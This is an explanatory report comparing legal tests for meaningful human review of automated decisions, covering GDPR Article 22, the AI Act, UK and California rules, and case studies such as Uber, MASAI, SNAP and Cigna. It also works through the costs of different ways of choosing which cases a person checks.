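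Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. The EU's data protection authorities have said in joint guidelines that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

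In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not owe the customer an explanation, and the lender usually could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

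According to a document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the outcome depends mainly on the score.

Suppose a lender's staff refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants below a certain score. The lender may still be able to show that its staff make the decisions, since most of these applicants could be poor risks. But it would need files showing what else the staff considered and examples of cases where that information changed the result, because signatures on the refusals would prove very little.

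The ruling also matters to agencies that use software only to choose whom to investigate, as the Dutch tax authority did in the childcare benefits scandal. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, advised that this kind of selection needs no specific law if it leads to an assessment with meaningful human intervention. The agency must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. The officials' reviews in the childcare scandal would probably not have counted as meaningful intervention, because nobody told the officials why the model had selected a family.

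### What "meaningful" involves

The same regulator gave a much fuller account in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a draft it published for comment in March. It completed the guidance in July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The draft covers rule-based software as well as trained models, and the regulator warns readers not to use it as a checklist.

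Reviewers should consider everything relevant to the decision, which may include facts the software didn't have. In one example in the draft, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. If reviewers are not free to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

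They also need to be competent, which means they should know enough to make the decision themselves and understand roughly how the software reaches its results and when it is likely to be wrong. In specialised fields such as medicine, one person may not have both kinds of knowledge, so the regulator suggests that experts in the subject work alongside experts in the software. It also cites an Austrian court ruling that deployers must train and instruct staff not to accept results uncritically.

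Reviewers must have authority in practice as well as on paper. The draft describes a manager who receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it names the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. Reviewers may also hesitate if their employer punishes them for mistakes or tells them whom to favour. In another example, an insurance claims company instructs its reviewers not to decide for policyholders too often.

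The regulator sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision. It considers human involvement weaker when a person only checks a finished result, but a thorough check before the final decision can still be meaningful.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest fine for automated decisions arose from a 2020 complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, about how Uber treated its drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed the complaint on behalf of 171 drivers. It covered the information Uber gave them, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automatic decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

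The complaint led to two fines against Uber before the regulator ruled on the automatic decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The first was €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and the second was €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended accounts when it flagged possible fraud, for example when a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. The Dutch regulator found that no human had been involved in these decisions. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

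The regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land (2026).

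Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies included human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. In a Reuters report by Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

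Dividing the fine by 126 drivers gives about €6.5 million each, but this is a poor measure of whether the fine was proportionate because the 126 leaves out four other years and every suspension for suspected fraud. Uber's stronger argument is that employees did review the permanent deactivations, which, if true, would make part of the regulator's case wrong. The GDPR requires deployers to be able to show that they comply, so Uber needs records made at the time showing who opened each driver's file before the account closed, and what they considered. A policy that promised reviews would be much weaker evidence.

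Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The outcome is hard to predict. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for the drivers.

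### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land points out that this would have changed the analysis of Uber's case. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

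The change may never happen. Member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament still had none, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

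### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding on public benefits or managing workers. Article 14 applies mainly to developers, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

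Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. An employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. Deployers must generally also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

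To check compliance with Article 14, an auditor would want the developer's instructions, the screen that reviewers see, and tests in which people like those reviewers tried to spot and correct wrong outputs. For Article 26, the auditor would ask for the reviewers' names, their training records, written confirmation of what they may overrule, and the logs. At the benefits agency, the auditor could then check the written confirmation by asking one of the listed reviewers to reverse a refusal in a test copy of the system.

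These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI built into products such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready in time.

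The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff in Article 4 of the Act. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now need only take measures to support this. The amendment did not remove the requirement in Article 26 to assign trained people to oversight.

### Why the two laws test different things

The test under Article 22 is whether a person took part in a particular decision, while the test under Article 14 is whether people can oversee the system. The tests differ because the two laws have different purposes.

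Article 22 of the GDPR comes from a 1978 French law that barred courts and officials from judging people by an automated profile alone. The EU adopted the idea in 1995 and later included it in the GDPR. Article 22 protects an individual against whoever decides about them, so it applies to one decision at a time, and a regulator usually examines that decision after it has caused harm.

Much of the AI Act's structure comes from product safety law. A developer has to comply before selling the system, when nobody has yet used it to make a decision. At that stage an inspector can check what the design allows people to do, but not whether they will do it. Article 26 fills part of this gap by requiring the deployer to choose suitable people to oversee the system.

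A system can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the benefits agency buys software with clear explanations and a working override button, but its officials approve every refusal without opening the file. The software may satisfy Article 14, but the refusals are still solely automated under Article 22. If officials instead investigate each claim from the beginning and give little weight to a poorly documented risk score, their decisions are probably outside Article 22. The developer may still have broken Article 14, because nobody can tell when the score is unreliable.

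A deployer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a person a real part in the decision, but adding a reviewer does not by itself take a high-risk system outside the AI Act. Article 22 also covers software that only follows fixed rules, which the AI Act mostly excludes.

### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect in February 2026.

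Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B keeps a ban on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person explicitly consents or strict legal conditions apply. For most other decisions, the deployer may let software decide alone if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

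A British benefits agency could let software refuse an ordinary pension claim without human involvement if it provided the required safeguards. But a disability claim depends on health data, so the agency would need explicit consent or a specific legal basis to automate the decision fully. Otherwise, an official would have to take a meaningful part in it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has long said that human involvement must be active. Under its guidance, a person must review the decision before it takes effect and have discretion to alter it, and simply applying what the system decided is not enough. In its 2026 inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A manager who merely sends the warning letter after such a flag is not meaningfully involved in the decision.

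Because the new articles permit more automation, British deployers have less reason to pretend that a person made a decision when software did. They can admit that the decision was automated and provide the safeguards. But many people will then get human attention only if they ask for it, and someone who cannot read the refusal letter may never ask.

### California's privacy rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but California now has two sets of rules. The first set, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, applies to businesses above a certain size that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. It does not cover public benefits agencies. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

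The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Unlike Article 22, the rules define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, must analyse the output and any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as substantially replacing human decision-making.

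The business must then notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. The best evidence that a reviewer was involved would be case notes that record information beyond the score and how it affected the outcome.

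### SB 947

The second set of rules, California's SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and its duties begin on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) has the full text.

An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

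An employer that relies primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for questions. The employee can ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used.

The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". An employer that dismisses someone because of a score and one brief comment from a supervisor could argue that the score was only one factor, and so avoid giving the notice. The burden of proof partly guards against this. In a case about these duties, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

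Corroboration could also be weak. A reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, so she could confirm a low customer rating by rechecking the same ratings. That would catch a calculation error but not malicious ratings from a group of customers. A good employer would require at least one source that the system had not used.

It is unclear how much the law will help people like Uber's drivers. The March 2026 version covered "deactivation" decisions, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). In the final version, the main duties apply to disciplining and terminating employees, and "deactivation" remains only in the clause on the burden of proof. The law defines employment broadly, but a 2020 ballot measure treats most of California's app-based drivers as independent contractors, so courts may have to decide whether the law covers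 them.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 126 people would pay $63,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Courts can also award damages and order the employer to change its practices, which will probably matter more to large companies.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | Information | Competence | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, as the Dutch regulator interprets it | All relevant facts, including those the system did not use | Can make the decision and broadly understands the system | Can overrule the system in practice | Before the final decision, with enough time for its seriousness |
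| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Necessary competence, training and support | Can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | While the system is in use |
| Articles 22A–22D UK GDPR | Enough for meaningful involvement | Not specified | Discretion to alter the decision, under the regulator's guidance | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards at the person's request |
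| California privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | When making the decision |
| SB 947, after primary reliance | Data behind the output or other supporting evidence | Not specified | A finding that the output is wrong prevents its use | Before the employer tells the employee |

Suppose a delivery company employs couriers in Paris, Manchester and Los Angeles, and all these rules are in force. A trained model gives each courier a fraud score, and the software blocks the accounts of those who score above 80. Every afternoon a clerk sees the names and scores of 200 couriers the software blocked that morning, with a button marked "confirm". She has two hours, or 36 seconds for each courier. She can't see their routes or messages, nobody has explained what the score means, and she has no way to restore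 an account. The company dismisses every courier whose block she confirms.

This review fails every test in the table. The clerk's only evidence is a number she cannot interpret. She has no power to change the result, and she takes no part in the decision until the courier has lost a morning's pay. In Paris, the company would need one of the exceptions to Article 22 and would also have broken the AI Act. In Manchester, it would have to give the couriers the safeguards for automated decisions. In Los Angeles, it would have to give them the protections in the privacy rules, and SB 947 would bar the dismissals because nobody had corroborated the scores.

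To repair the process, the company could have a trained reviewer examine each case before dismissal. The reviewer would see the route and the courier's explanation, and would have the power to clear the courier. A reviewer would also need to check each case before the software blocked an account, unless the company had a lawful basis for automatic suspension. At ten minutes each, 200 cases a day would take more than 33 hours, or the work of about five people. The company might instead raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer couriers.

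### Do the tests reward paperwork?

A company that does not want to pay for five reviewers could try to improve its paperwork instead. It could give the clerk a training certificate, write a policy that allows overrides and add a box for her reasons, where she would enter the same sentence 200 times. None of these laws requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the system's errors. Large companies can also afford lawyers to produce convincing records, while a small employer with a careful manager may have almost no records.

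The Dutch regulator's draft guidance repeats the European authorities' warning that deployers cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It suggests checking what reviewers do by testing them with deliberately planted errors, a method it compares to mystery shopping. A deployer can also have reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's output, count how often they overrule it, and follow up complaints. The regulator adds that the way a deployer monitors reviewers can discourage them from questioning the software, so reviewers need to know that the aim is to test the process.

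This is a good answer only if deployers run the tests honestly. They could plant obvious errors, or tell staff to overrule a few decisions each week to improve the figures. The guidance sets no pass mark, and its suggestions are not binding. An outsider should therefore ask to see the planted errors as well as the results, and choose some of the errors if possible. The delivery company's clerk would fail even an easy test, such as a planted fraud case against a courier who was on holiday that day, because she would have no way to know the courier was away.

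## Choosing which decisions a person checks

The delivery company could hire five reviewers for the 200 couriers it blocks each day, or it could have fewer people review only some of the cases. Any deployer with more decisions than its reviewers can check faces this choice. Which cases a reviewer should read depends on what the reviewer is meant to do, which many deployers have never decided.

### What the person is there for

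In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process. The most familiar is correction, in which a reviewer may fix a plain mistake, counter a bias, or adapt a generally sound answer to unusual circumstances. For example, software may estimate a treatment's risk assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, while the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

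A person can also provide resilience, by taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down. Some people are there to give reasons for a decision, so that the people it affects can accept or contest it. Others are there out of respect for the dignity of those affected, or to bear responsibility for the outcome. A person can add friction by deliberately slowing a process down, or act as an interface, like a clerk who types in a claimant's answers. The last two roles, which do little for the claimant, are the "stand-in", who shows that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation, and the "warm body", who keeps a job that software might have taken.

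If the purpose of review is to correct errors, the reviewer should read the files most likely to contain one. If it is to give people reasons, the official should concentrate on refusals, because few people ask why their claim was approved. If it is to protect dignity, checking a sample is not enough, because a claimant gains nothing from an official's careful reading of somebody else's file. If it is resilience, someone has to watch the totals and be able to stop the system, but nobody has to read individual files.

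Crootof and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether adding a person has helped unless the deployer knows what that person's role is. They also point out that some roles have nothing to do with accuracy. An agency may reasonably let an official hear every disability claimant in person even if the official makes slightly more mistakes than the software, but it should know that it is giving up some accuracy to do so.

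### Checking every decision

If reviewers read every case, the agency cannot leave out one that needed checking. This approach suits small numbers of very serious decisions, such as a few hundred orders a year to take children into care.

At the benefits agency, checking all 100,000 claims at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 16 full-time officials. At the catch rate of 60% and false override rate of 1% assumed earlier, reviewers would correct 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong decisions but overturn 980 of the 98,000 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions would fall only to 1,780.

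Suppose the system refuses 30,000 claims and approves 70,000, and gets 1,000 of each wrong. The agency pays for 25,000 hours of review to protect claimants. The reviewers miss 400 of the wrong refusals and turn 690 correct approvals into refusals, so the agency wrongly refuses 1,090 people, compared with 1,000 without review.

### Why people miss rare errors

The 60% catch rate may be optimistic, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

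This differs slightly from the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in plant operators. In vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, but in these searches, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, the image stays in view until the person decides to move on. People still miss rare targets, partly because they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

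Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right. But this also produced more false alarms, which at a benefits agency would be false overrides.

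These experiments used images, while errors in benefit decisions more often involve a contradiction between two documents, so the size of the effect may differ. Still, an agency whose reviewers find an error in one file out of 50 has little reason to expect that telling them to be careful will be enough.

### Checking only refusals

An agency can reduce the work by having officials read only the decisions that go against someone. Reading the 30,000 refusals would take 7,500 hours. At the same catch rate, reviewers would correct 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals. They could not turn an approval into a refusal, because they would never see one. That leaves 400 people wrongly refused, compared with 1,090 when officials check everything. Reviewers would also wrongly approve 290 claims, so the case for this arrangement is strong if the agency considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment.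 An official who upholds a refusal can also explain it.

The 1,000 wrong approvals remain, and some of those claimants will later face demands for repayment. The agency must also define "refusal" carefully. If the software awards a pension at two-thirds of the correct amount, its records will show an approval, and no official will read the file.

Michigan adopted a check of this kind after its unemployment agency's software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud. The software sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong. To settle a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding.

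In the cases where a person had already taken part, 44% of the findings were wrong. Reviewers may have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But a 44% error rate in fraud accusations is still disastrous for the people accused. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Michigan needed to withdraw or repair MIDAS before deciding who should check its findings.

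### Checking the riskiest decisions

Another way to reduce the work is to estimate which decisions are most likely to be wrong and send only those to a person. Suppose the benefits agency can rank its claims by risk, and the top 10% contain 60% of the errors. Reviewers then read 10,000 files in 2,500 hours. Of those files, 1,200 contain errors, so the share of wrong cases among those reviewed rises from 2% to 12%. The other 90,000 files contain 800 errors that no reviewer will see.

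With the same 60% catch rate and 1% false override rate, reviewers correct 720 errors and introduce 88. The agency ends the year with 1,368 wrong decisions, compared with 1,780 if it checked every file, and does a tenth of the work. The total is lower because reviewers see fewer correct decisions that they could wrongly override. If the false override rate were below about 0.5%, checking every file would leave fewer errors but still take ten times the work.

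The low-prevalence effect strengthens the case for selection, because a reviewer who finds an error in about one file in eight has more reason to stay alert. If that raised the catch rate to 75%, the total would fall to 1,188. But the improvement may be smaller, because an error rate of 12% is only slightly above the 10% that Dewis and colleagues used as their low-prevalence condition. Reviewers who expect errors may also see some that aren't there.

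Which cases a person checks depends on how the agency ranks the files. The easiest method is to send people the cases the system marks as uncertain. That catches borderline cases but misses confident errors. For example, it would not have caught the error when INSS's software refused Josélia de Brito's pension because a register listed her as a man. A fixed rule either applies or doesn't, so this method would not have flagged any refusals under the maternity rule.

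A better score uses past decisions that people have carefully checked to estimate how often similar ones were wrong. The agency can add simple warning signs, such as a form that contradicts an attached document, or a claimant recorded as a man who applies at the age when women can retire. The ranking should also reflect how much harm an error would do. A claim with a 5% chance of a $6,000 error has an expected error of $300, so it should come before one with a 30% chance of a $100 error, which has an expected error of $30.

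Even a good score can cause problems once it is in use. If the agency updates the score using only the files that reviewers have read, it will learn nothing about the errors in the other 90,000. Dishonest claimants may learn what a low-risk claim looks like and imitate it. A reviewer may also ask a selected claimant for more documents and hold up the payment, so a score that keeps selecting the same group of honest people makes them wait longer than everyone else.

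### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether software could match human attention to risk by choosing which mammograms needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four sites to the usual double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

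In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The radiologists could see the score while they read, but they saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only after looking for themselves.

The researchers showed radiologists the score to help them miss fewer cancers where cancer was likely and recall fewer healthy women for further tests where it was not. This could have made the radiologists defer to the software, but they continued to disagree with it. For examinations with roughly the top 1% of scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

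The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and false alarms were almost equal at 772 and 765. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

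In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 under standard double reading. That is 82 cases against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Chance could explain the difference, since the results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and they did. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and cleared the same share of healthy women.

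The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls relatively few women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, and in a German study of 463,094 women, from 5.7 to 6.7. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

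At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, which is its most important limit for a benefits agency. The trial supports moving second readers to the risky cases, but it provides no evidence that an agency can safely leave the other 90% to software alone. The trial also introduced the selection, the visible score and the marks together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### A simulation of food-benefit errors

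SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food, is closer to the benefits agency. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of its cost if their payment error rate, the share of benefit money they overpay or underpay, is 6% or more. This gives them a strong reason to correct mistakes before they pay the benefits.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a computer simulation to compare ways of choosing what to check. The cases came from real audits, but no AI system read any files. Chohlas-Wood assumed success rates for the AI system and the reviewers.

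One method uses a statistical model to rank cases by risk. Reviewers then search certain parts of the riskiest files, such as earned income. Searching one part is assumed to take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Another method uses a language model to compare the documents with what the caseworker entered and flag specific discrepancies. The assumptions here are that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. A combined method has reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

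Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, risk ranking alone 25, and flags alone 19. In the typical jurisdiction, risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method. Much of that advantage comes from assuming that checking a flag takes half as long as searching part of a file and succeeds more often. When Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions, the combined method still cost less in most jurisdictions. But flags alone brought from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which errors he assumed the AI could detect.

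The simulation is most useful for showing which errors each method misses. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file contains no contradiction to flag, but a risk model may still select the household because similar households have often had errors. In the Massachusetts simulation, reviewers ran out of flagged cases before the state reached the threshold. The results probably overstate how well all three methods work, because the simulated reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one.

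The payment error rate also comes from a sample of households that receive benefits, so wrongly refused families do not affect it. A state could meet the target while turning away people like de Brito. Chohlas-Wood notes that his simulation does not show whether these checks would reduce wrongful denials.

### Auditing afterwards

SNAP's error rates come from checks made after payment. Each month, states draw a random sample of cases, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. A deployer could rely on audits like these and let its software make every decision without a prior check.

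Nobody has to wait for an official under this arrangement, and the auditors can spend longer on each file. A random sample can also include errors that no risk score would have flagged. If auditors had read a random sample of INSS's maternity refusals, they would probably have noticed how many applicants had misunderstood the same question.

But an audit comes too late for most of the people harmed. If the benefits agency audits 1,000 random claims, it will find and can correct about 20 errors. The other 1,980 remain unless the auditors recognise a common cause and search for every case that shares it. Leaving errors uncorrected may be acceptable when renewing parking permits, but not when stopping someone's only income. An audit is also easy to postpone, because no claimant is waiting for the result.

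The table shows what each arrangement would do at the benefits agency. The first three rows use the same catch rate and false override rate. The last assumes that auditors spend an hour on each file and make no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Files read | Hours | Share of those files that are wrong | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every decision | 100,000 | 25,000 | 2% | 1,780 |
| Check only refusals | 30,000 | 7,500 | 3.3% | 1,690 |
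| Check the riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 12% | 1,368 |
| Audit 1,000 at random afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1,980 |

The last column treats all errors as equally bad. Anyone who cares most about wrongful refusals might choose the second row over the third.

### Canada's impact levels

Before an automated system starts work, Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement the system needs. Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about how they will reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, and whether the department can reverse the decision. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, from little or none to very high.

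The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows software to decide alone at Levels I and II, where the effects are usually brief and reversible. At Levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on the system's decisions.

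A department has to publish its assessment, so outsiders can challenge it. But the scoring has weaknesses. Impact on people accounts for at most 52 of the 169 risk points, while questions about data account for 55. A project with the maximum for impact and for the type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would score 60, or 36%, and fall into Level II. Few real projects would score like that, but the example shows that low scores elsewhere can offset a severe impact. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk makes a project look safer.

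A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk also gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A project with a score of 58% would drop to about 49%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The reduction may be reasonable if the precautions work, but the department gets it before it has results to show that they do.

The levels also apply to a whole system, even though its decisions may differ greatly in importance. A system that mostly changes addresses but occasionally ends a pension needs different checks for each kind of decision. Requiring a person to make every final decision at Level III brings back the problems of checking everything, including long runs of correct files.

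### A mix of checks for the benefits agency

The benefits agency could combine several arrangements. An official could read every decision that would end an existing payment, whatever its risk score, because the person affected may depend on the money and deserves an explanation. For the most serious of these, the agency could follow the EDPS's advice and have two people judge the case independently, rather than search the file together. Reviewers could then read the riskiest of the remaining claims, ranked by both likely harm and chance of error.

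The agency should also draw a random sample of both approvals and refusals from the files nobody has read. If 90,000 unread files contain 800 errors, a sample of 1,000 should contain about nine. If auditors find 30 instead, the unread files probably contain about 2,700 errors, and the agency should send more of those files to reviewers until it has fixed the score.

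## Giving reviewers the means to disagree

Suppose the benefits agency has picked the 10,000 files its officials will read. An official can agree with the software just by clicking a button, but to disagree she needs time to read the file, and the file must contain something the software missed or misread. She also needs to know enough about pensions to recognise the mistake, have the authority to change the decision, and believe that her manager won't hold the override against her.

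Deployers often meet only some of these conditions. A reviewer who has full authority but no case file will agree with the software almost every time, and so will one who has the complete file but whose manager forbids overrides.

### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

In many American states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PXDX to check whether the test or treatment on a claim was on a list of those it accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not on the list, a company doctor signed the refusal. Internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined in 2023 show that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor signed 121,000 of the refusals.

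Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing any patient records, so more time alone would not have helped them assess the cases. Cigna also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor apparently had the records too, so access to the file may not help much if the reviewer works for the organisation that made the first decision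 and reads the file to defend that decision.

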